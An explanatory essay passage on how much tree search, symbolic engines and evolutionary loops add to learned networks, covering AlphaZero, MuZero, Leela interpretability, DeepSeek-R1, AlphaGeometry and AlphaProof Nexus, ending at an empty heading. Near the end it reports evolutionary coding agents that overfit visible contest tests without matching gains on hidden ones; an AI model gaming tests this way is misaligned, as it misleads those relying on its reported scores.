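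By 2026 Marcus was more confident. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that neurosymbolic methods are the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus adds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to a list of neurosymbolic successes that already included AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. He cites as evidence its leaked source code, which has a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules. He concludes that adding symbolic parts can achieve "a lot more than scaling alone".

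The leaked code shows that Claude Code has symbolic parts, but not how much they contribute. To find out, someone would have to run the same language model with a much simpler program around it, then compare the gain from the symbolic parts with the gain from a better model.

### What would count against each view

A hand-built component that kept its advantage at every scale would count against Sutton. Go's symmetries would make a good test. Researchers could train AlphaZero with and without them, on the same number of games and with the same computation, then repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of both. Sutton's view implies that the advantage from the symmetries should shrink and perhaps reverse. If it stayed the same or grew, the symmetries would be human knowledge worth keeping.

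An agent that matched AlphaZero with similar resources, but without its built-in search or rules, would weaken Marcus's case. A system that learned many different kinds of task without the items on his list would weaken it more, because it would count against his wider claim about intelligence. For example, he suggested in 2018 that understanding language might require built-in operations on syntactic trees. Language models have since become fluent without them, though Marcus would say that fluency is not reliable understanding.

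Both views are hard to refute as stated. Sutton gives no date for the "long run" in which general methods win, so he could answer any lasting success of built-in knowledge by saying that the long run has not arrived yet. Marcus counts so many systems as neurosymbolic that almost any successful product could support his view. A useful forecast would name a component, a task and the amount of computation at which the component should stop helping with that task.

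## How much playing strength is lost when search is removed?

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero with the tree search switched off, so that the network alone chose each move. In a tournament with five seconds per move, Silver and colleagues obtained these ratings:

| Player | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days of training) | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
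| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowered the rating by 2,130 Elo points. The network alone was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion using a tree search that ran on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

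### What a gap of 2,130 points means

The standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings. When D is 200, E is 0.24. When D is 2,130, E is about 1 in 210,000.

That figure would be hard to check directly. If the searching player takes five seconds per move and a game lasts 200 moves, 210,000 games would take one machine more than three years and produce one win on average. A rating program instead combines results against opponents of intermediate strength, on the assumption that the differences in strength add up. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out that this assumption can fail completely, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one rival and loses to the other.

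Games between related programs can also distort the scale. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Jones measured a similar sensitivity in Hex, where he trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method. Ten times as much training computation was worth about 510 points when every player met every other, and about 600 when each player met only one top opponent. AlphaGo Zero clearly lost a great deal of strength without search, but the exact number of points is a poor measure of how much.

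### Why the gap does not divide the credit

The Elo scale has no natural zero, so the ratings can't be used to calculate what share of the playing strength comes from the network. Counting 3,055 points for the network and 2,130 for the search would give the network 59% of the total, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that share to 66% without changing any predicted game results.

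The value of each part also depends on the other. The two changes in network design each brought AlphaGo Zero about 600 points, but DeepMind measured both gains with the search running. Merging the policy and value networks helped partly because one network takes less computation than two. This left time for more simulations, so some of that gain came from additional search.

In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) kept trained networks fixed and changed only the search. Different move orders often lead to the same chess position, which an ordinary search tree stores and evaluates several times. Their search merges these branches and reuses the evaluation. They report that this and several smaller changes made the program significantly stronger in chess and in crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board.

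A more basic problem with dividing the credit is that AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search, and what it learned stays in the weights when search is off. The 2,130 points measure only how much search adds during play to a network already trained with search, so they can't be used to estimate how good the network would have been without that training.

A full experiment would train one network with search and one without, then test each playing with and without search. DeepMind ran this test only on the network trained with search.

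### Removing search from training

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the full experiment. It tested MuZero, which learns its own model of each game, on eight tasks. MuZero uses search to produce the targets that its network learns to match, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off separately.

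In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the complete system scores 100. None of the three versions used search after training.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah, a simulated running robot | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
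| Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median of all eight tasks | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Except in Go and Acrobot, removing search after training hardly reduced the performance of a network that had trained with it. In Go, it reduced MuZero's win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, from 72% to 40%. By the Elo formula, that is a loss of about 230 points, far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. But MuZero played on a much smaller board and used only 150 simulations per move, so there was less search to remove.

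Training also gave reasonable results with a search that looked only two moves ahead, even in Sokoban and Go. Boige and colleagues similarly found that one move of lookahead was enough to train accurate values in Connect Four and Hex.

Even the most restricted version tested by Hamrick and colleagues, which had a median score of 46.7, looked one step ahead to produce its targets. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) describes a version of MuZero trained without any search. In Ms. Pacman, this version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, but it also used a different learning method, so the lack of search may not explain the whole difference. In the same game, six simulations per move were enough for MuZero to learn an effective policy, although more simulations gave much better results.

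More search during play doesn't always help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal system. Replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, greatly reduced performance. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, a program that tried each action once and chose the one with the highest value did much worse than the network's policy without any search. The network's values are probably unreliable for moves that its policy rarely chooses, since few training games contain them. MCTS mostly avoids these moves because the policy guides its search.

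*AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) keeps the search but does not train the network to copy it. The program makes small random changes to the network's weights, tests each altered network with the search, and shifts the weights towards the changes that scored better. This method beat the usual AlphaZero training across several puzzles and planning tasks. In a task where an agent collects targets on a grid, scores improved even though the network became no better at predicting the search's choices or the final score. A network can apparently become more useful to a search without learning to predict its choices better. The networks were tiny and the tasks had no opponent, so the method may not work as well in Go. It also runs the search in every training game, so search still influences the weights through the scores.

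### Exchanging training for search in Hex

The more a network has been trained, the less search it needs to reach a given strength. Jones measured this trade-off on a 9×9 Hex board, where the older program MoHex plays perfectly and so provides a fixed standard. He saved copies of his networks at many stages of training, then had them play with search trees ranging from 1 position, which amounts to using the network alone, to 512.

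With ten times as much training computation, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength. A player that needed to search 512 positions per move would need about 34 after that increase. At the same rate, about 200 times as much training computation would replace the search entirely.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought search took much less compute than training and did not expect one to replace the other so easily. He suggested that the key difference is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Training is done once, but search runs on every move, so more training is worthwhile for a program that will play often.

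Jones's result shows that training can replace search during play, but all of his networks trained with a search of 64 positions per move, so it doesn't show that they could have become equally strong without search in training. The board was also small enough that a network with about 500,000 weights could play perfectly. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full Go board, and the exchange rate between training and search could be quite different there.

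Network size also complicates the exchange. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making rows. If their results applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero could have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times larger, but they warn that the results may not carry over to such different games. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so under a time limit a smaller network with more search may play better.

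### Positions per second, and Stockfish's own network

AlphaZero and the conventional programs it played against divided the work between evaluation and search differently. In 2017, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. In shogi, the figures were 40,000 for AlphaZero and 35 million for Elmo. In both games, the conventional program searched about 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero.

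These figures understate how much AlphaZero depended on search. When Silver and colleagues increased the thinking time from 40 milliseconds per move, AlphaZero improved more than either opponent.

In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, a technique that came from computer shogi. In 2023 they removed the hand-written evaluation but kept the alpha-beta search. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can reuse most of its previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions per second on ordinary processors.

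The new version was much stronger than its predecessor. Because the search stayed largely the same, this is good evidence that a learned evaluation is better than one written by experts. It also shows that a top chess program needs neither a deep network nor Monte Carlo tree search. But it is not evidence against search itself, because the program uses the small network within a very large search. The network's knowledge also depends on search, because it learned from positions that chess programs had already analysed.

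### What the network absorbs and what search still supplies

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tried to separate the skill a network has learned from the skill that the surrounding program adds during play. For 19×19 Go and 9×9 Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, they wrote tactical rules that identify urgent moves, such as blocking a row that is about to win. They trained one network using a version of AlphaZero's search with these rules and another using a version without them, then tested both networks with the rules on and off.

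The table gives the percentage of positions in which the program found a necessary defensive move.

| Game | Training | Tested without the rules | Tested with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | Without the rules | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku | With the rules | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go | Without the rules | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go | With the rules | 33.8% | 99.6% |

The scores with the rules on are close to 100% by design, because the rules restrict the search to the urgent moves they find. The column without the rules is the useful comparison. Training with the rules improved the network itself, but most of the skill disappeared when Li and colleagues switched the rules off.

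An ordinary ablation would compare a system that never used the rules with one that used them in both training and play. In Gomoku the difference would be about 86 percentage points, fewer than 13 of which came from what the network had learned. A stronger complete system is therefore not proof that its network has learned more.

The network also learned when the rules only raised the probabilities of urgent moves instead of forbidding other moves. When tested without the rules, this version did almost as well in Go as the version trained with forbidden moves, and slightly better in Gomoku.

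This experiment removed the tactical rules but kept the search, which ran 32 simulations per move in every test, so even the scores without the rules depend partly on search. In Gomoku, training with the rules raised the network's own probability for good tactical moves only from 2.5% to 3.4%, yet the program found nearly twice as many necessary defences. The search apparently turned a small change in the network's probabilities into a different choice of move.

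The players were also weak. Each Go network trained on about 1,300 games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million, so a stronger network might absorb much more. The networks' gains were narrow. In one Gomoku run, training with the rules gave an advantage of 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of threat, but only 1.3 points on arrangements unlike any in the training set. With the rules switched on, every network defended correctly in 97% of those unfamiliar positions.

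## Can a network learn to do the search itself?

Switching off a program's tree search removes only the search that engineers wrote. The trained network may still search while it computes its output. An agent that looks end-to-end learned may therefore work much like AlphaZero, so checking its code for a search procedure isn't enough to classify it.

A network that plays well without a programmed search may only have stored the results of earlier searches, for example by learning what winning positions tend to look like. A stronger claim is that the network itself searches, working out possible moves and their consequences in a position that is new to it. A further claim is that it does this as well as a programmed search.

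### Chess without a programmed search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play chess without tree search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

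The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

In blitz games on Lichess, this program reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and may punish tactical mistakes more severely. People and programs also rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable. The 2895 rating therefore measures the program's strength among human blitz players, not its strength in general.

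Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, which included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero:

| Player | Programmed search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's value network alone | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
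| The 270-million-weight transformer | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |

The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search. But it was 412 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it.

It also had trouble finishing games. When several moves seemed certain to win, it could switch between plans without carrying any of them out. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so the program still used some search. The network's only input is the current position, so it also can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

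Memorisation can't explain these results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. But Stockfish's search produced every estimate the network learned from, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to surpass it by much. Their experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds and apply it to new positions, but not whether the network does this by calculating ahead or by recognising patterns that usually go with a good score.

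### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Researchers have to examine a network's internal calculations to find out whether it looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

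To make it less likely that simple rules of thumb would be enough, the researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect its choice of the knight move.

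To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, in a way that altered the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original. If this changes the output, the network must have been using information stored at that square. Copying the activations for the third move's destination, h4 in the example, had a large effect, equivalent on average to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Copying those for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

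A second intervention tested how this information reaches the first move. In this transformer, attention heads move information between squares, and one head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the number controlling this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.

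They also trained a probe, a small separate model, to read the third move from the activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the causal claim depends on the two interventions.

The third move in this count is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Another intervention suggested that the network also considers what this move would achieve, such as checkmate. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search, or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. The network had also learned from games that an earlier version played using tree search, so its training may have depended on a programmed search.

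### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no programmed search to learn from and no simulator to plan with. In this version of the puzzle, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's memory has a cell for each square of the grid, and its network repeats its calculation three times before every action.

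Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route was blocked, the agent often replaced it with a longer one.

To test whether these plans controlled the agent's behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. If the plans were only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network, this should not have affected the agent's route. But when they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. In levels where the choice was how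 to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

The agent's plans also became more accurate, and it solved more levels, when Bush and colleagues gave it extra time by making it stand still for five steps. This is hard to explain if the network only stores answers, because a stored answer should not improve with more calculation.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Some of its weights encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a simulator. It also uses a form of backtracking, in which obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned route and erase its last steps, which lets another route take over.

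The Sokoban agent is therefore better evidence than Leela that a network can perform a search, and its plans can cover the rest of a level. But Sokoban is a small puzzle, and the layout of the agent's memory matches the puzzle's grid. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

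### Search written out as text

A language model can also search in its output by writing down possibilities and reading them back as it continues. This lets it calculate for longer than a single pass through its layers allows.

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared this with a programmed search. They trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on board-game positions written as text, with evaluations from game engines. For external search, a Monte Carlo tree search program used the model to evaluate moves. In chess, the model also predicted the legal moves and resulting positions, so the search did not need a programmed simulator. The model's estimated chess rating rose from 2,923 without search to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000.

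For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write out a small search tree, with candidate moves, replies and values, and then its final choice. Its play improved as they let it write larger trees. The network performed this search itself, with no outside program controlling it. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a search, but not that it would invent one, because the researchers designed the procedure and the model learned it from trees that Stockfish had evaluated.

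### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a language model with tree search, then got better results without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both attempts.

In the successful one, a model called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked the final results. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

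A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and we count only correctness, each correct answer has an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek did not grade the steps leading to an answer or tell the model how to reason. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

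DeepSeek calls this ability "in-context search". It reports that taking the most common of 64 separate answers raised the score of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1, the finished model, scored 79.8% with a single answer. Within one long answer, a model can return to a mistake and correct it, which it can't do across separate attempts. Still, this evidence comes from behaviour, and is weaker than the evidence from interventions in the Sokoban agent.

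The failed attempt followed AlphaZero's design. The model divided its answers into steps, and Monte Carlo tree search explored possible steps, guided by a value model. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process. But text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so DeepSeek limited the branches at each step, which could trap the search among mediocre answers. Training a value model to judge unfinished answers was also hard, and a poor value model misdirects the whole search.

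AlphaProof avoids much of this difficulty because Lean checks every step, but DeepSeek had no such check on half-finished reasoning.

DeepSeek says its failure does not show that the approach can't work, and later research supports this caution. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion weights. It reports an average of 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for models of that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. R1's base model was more than 400 times larger, so it is unclear whether the same method would have helped DeepSeek.

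Researchers have also found planning inside language models that is not visible in their text. Lindsey and colleagues first found it in a proprietary model in 2025, according to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which replicates the result on open models. In the best-known example, the model prepares a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads to it. This shows that the model looks ahead, but not that it compares many alternatives as a tree search does.

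### How learned search compares with programmed search

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network ranked highest after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output did not. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions. But the last layers favoured safer moves, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

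The tree search used in Leela's training preferred the correct move in 99.4% of the same puzzles. This comparison exaggerates the general difference between the search and the network, because Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles that the network gets wrong. But it shows that a programmed search can correct the network's bias towards safe moves with enough simulations.

A simple procedure outside the network, taking the most common of several answers, also raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. R1 solved 90% of the problems in at least one of 64 attempts.

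The number of layers limits how far a network can look ahead in a single pass, whereas a programmed search can look further by running longer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps ahead when searching a graph, a set of points joined by links. With five layers it can look five steps ahead, and with ten layers, 129. The limit rises quickly with depth, but we can't use this result to calculate how far ahead a chess network could look, because it applies to abstract graphs.

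In Sokoban, the learned search may be better than a programmed one. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents of the type they studied outperformed MuZero, which uses a programmed tree search. They suggest that these agents may compete so well with systems that only search forwards because they search from both ends. If so, MuZero's disadvantage comes from its engineers' choice to search only forwards, and a programmed search that also worked backwards from the targets might remove it.

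## How much do the engineered parts add in mathematics and programming?

In chess and Go, researchers can switch off the search and let the network play alone. Systems for mathematics and programming have three main parts that researchers can remove or replace: a generator that proposes steps or programs, a search that decides which proposals to pursue, and a checker that tests the results.

### AlphaGeometry with and without its language model

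AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine first attempts each problem alone. The language model suggests a construction, such as the midpoint of a line, only when the engine gets stuck. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh, Wu and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems. The engine alone solved 14, and the complete system solved 25.

The engine also contributed to the model's 11 additional solutions. The researchers ran it on nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and extracted 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of these proofs needed a point that wasn't in the theorem's statement, and the model was trained on them to choose which points to add. As with AlphaZero's network, part of what the model learned came from an engineered program.

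AlphaGeometry normally keeps the 512 most promising sets of constructions as it searches. When Trinh and colleagues reduced this number to eight, it still solved 21 problems, so a small part of the search provided most of the benefit.

Later researchers found stronger competitors that use no machine learning. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s. It turns the points into coordinates and the theorem into polynomial equations, then calculates whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the 15.

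In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with random choices. Their program adds a few random points, runs a deduction engine and repeats this up to 4,096 times per problem. A second version, HAGeo, favors points in special positions, such as a point where three lines happen to cross.

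| Method | Learned part | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | General language model | 15 |
| Wu's method alone | None | 15 |
| Engine with fixed human rules for adding points | None | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | None | 21 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | None | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Specialised language model | 25 |
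| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Specialised language model | 27 |
| HAGeo | None | 28 |

An average IMO gold medallist would solve about 26 of these problems. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 instead of 25, because they found a mistake in one of its published proofs.

The language model therefore seems to add 11 solved problems, seven or none, depending on what replaces it. The comparison with random points isn't a clean ablation, because Duan and colleagues also rebuilt the engine. Theirs runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point, a common trick in hard proofs. On a larger set of 409 problems, with similar numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and HAGeo 64%, though AlphaGeometry's search was much narrower than in its original tests. Still, guessing apparently works well enough once deduction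 is fast and reliable.

AlphaGeometry 2 later solved all 30 problems, but it is hard to say which part of the system was responsible. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger language model, a new search, a much faster engine and a richer formal language. Of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, the first system could solve 27 and AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 42. The share of problems that the formal language could express rose from 66% to 88%. If the first system had solved the newly expressible problems at the same rate as those it could already express, the richer hand-written language alone would have added about nine of the 15 extra solutions.

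### AlphaProof Nexus: four agents, nine problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison in research mathematics. It compares four agents with different amounts of engineering, all built with AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework that combines general language models with Lean.

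The basic agent gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a Lean file with the theorem and a placeholder for the proof. Gemini edits the file, and Lean checks each edit and returns any error messages. If gaps remain at the end of a session, Gemini adds a comment with lessons from the session, and a new session starts from the same file. Several copies of the agent work in parallel without sharing anything.

A second agent can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A third adds an evolutionary loop based on AlphaEvolve, in which the copies share a collection of unfinished proofs. Lean doesn't score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them by how promising they look. The program converts the rankings to Elo ratings, then uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule to choose which proof to work on next. The full agent has both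 AlphaProof and the evolutionary loop.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by February 2026. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine were questions from 1970, though other mathematicians later noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered them. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had picked these conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, so the success rate across all the encyclopedia's conjectures would probably be lower.

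The team then tested all four agents on the nine Erdős problems. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on most of the others. The table shows two problems with opposite results. Each figure is the share of ten trials that succeeded, with ten copies of the model working in each.

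| Agent | Problem 125 | Problem 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 80% |
| With AlphaProof | 20% | 80% |
| With evolution | 0% | 30% |
| Full | 50% | 10% |

Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one written in base 3 and the other in base 4, using only the digits 0 and 1. The question is whether such sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The full agent did clearly better on this problem, although the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten trials. On problem 152, the added components seem to have made the results worse.

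The comparison includes only the nine problems that the full agent had already solved, so it is unknown whether the basic agent could have solved any of the 344 that the full agent failed to solve. Problem 152 suggests this is possible, since the full agent solved it in only one of ten new trials while the basic agent usually succeeded. The selection therefore favours the full agent, which makes the basic agent's nine out of nine more impressive.

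But the basic agent had an advantage too. It made 100 attempts at each problem, and the team already knew that such a system could solve all nine. In the original run, nobody knew which of the 353 problems were worth the money. So we can't conclude that the basic agent would have found the same nine solutions for the same total cost. To find out, someone would have to run both agents on new open problems with equal budgets.

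Changing the generator had a much larger effect than changing the search. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. Giving one of the smaller models access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof's own tree search, given about 64 TPU-hours per problem, also solved none. The team ran AlphaProof at less than full strength, without the test-time training that Hubert and colleagues used to solve the hardest Olympiad problems.

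### Evolution against repeated sampling

DeepMind ran its own ablations of AlphaEvolve on two problems, matrix multiplication and the arrangement of touching spheres. Its white paper reports that results got worse without the evolutionary loop, when the model always started from the same program, and also when the system used only a small language model. This is evidence that the loop helps, but two problems are a narrow basis for judging a system that people use on many.

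In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared evolution with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the white paper. They used the open system ShinkaEvolve in place of AlphaEvolve and gave every method a $20 budget for Gemini 2.5 models.

The simplest method is to sample many independent programs from the model and keep the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more complex method, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and then generates another batch. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Sequential sampling doesn't favour high-scoring programs, so it lacks the selection step of evolutionary search, but it does let the model build on earlier work. This may be most of what the evolutionary loop contributes.

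Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these wins may be luck. The cheap methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on some problems. For touching spheres in 11 dimensions, the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that an elaborate search is not clearly better than a simple one on a $20 budget. It does not show whether evolution helps more in long runs.

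Expert hints can distort such comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes advice about where to put large circles and which optimisation software to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. If a researcher gives the hints to one system but not its competitor, readers may mistake the effect of the hints for a better search.

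In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four open systems and five language models on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over the course of the run in 118 of the 121 runs. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to the program's basic design were rarer but more likely to improve the score.

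To see how much of the improvement came from adjusting numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the constants in programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, using a standard optimisation method that tested only 24 settings per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. In one case, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

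The evolutionary loop still had to produce the program before its constants could be tuned, so tuning replaces only the later part of a run. AlphaEvolve also uses far more samples than these runs did, and an algorithm such as its method for 4×4 matrices might need a long series of changes. But in ordinary runs, much of the engineered search seems to use a lot of compute just to choose constants.

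A high score can also be misleading in programming contests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems, meaning their programs had improved on the visible tests without a matching gain on the hidden ones. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost about as many despite a better score on the visible tests.

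Gideoni and colleagues found a similar problem when they used search programs to design sequences of language-model calls for solving competition mathematics. The usual practice is to test each design three times and keep the best. Because the scores are noisy, this often selects a design that was just lucky, which had made search look more useful than it was. After ten tests each, ShinkaEvolve's designs were no better than those from random sampling, and both did worse than taking the most common of several answers.

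### Proofs without a formal checker

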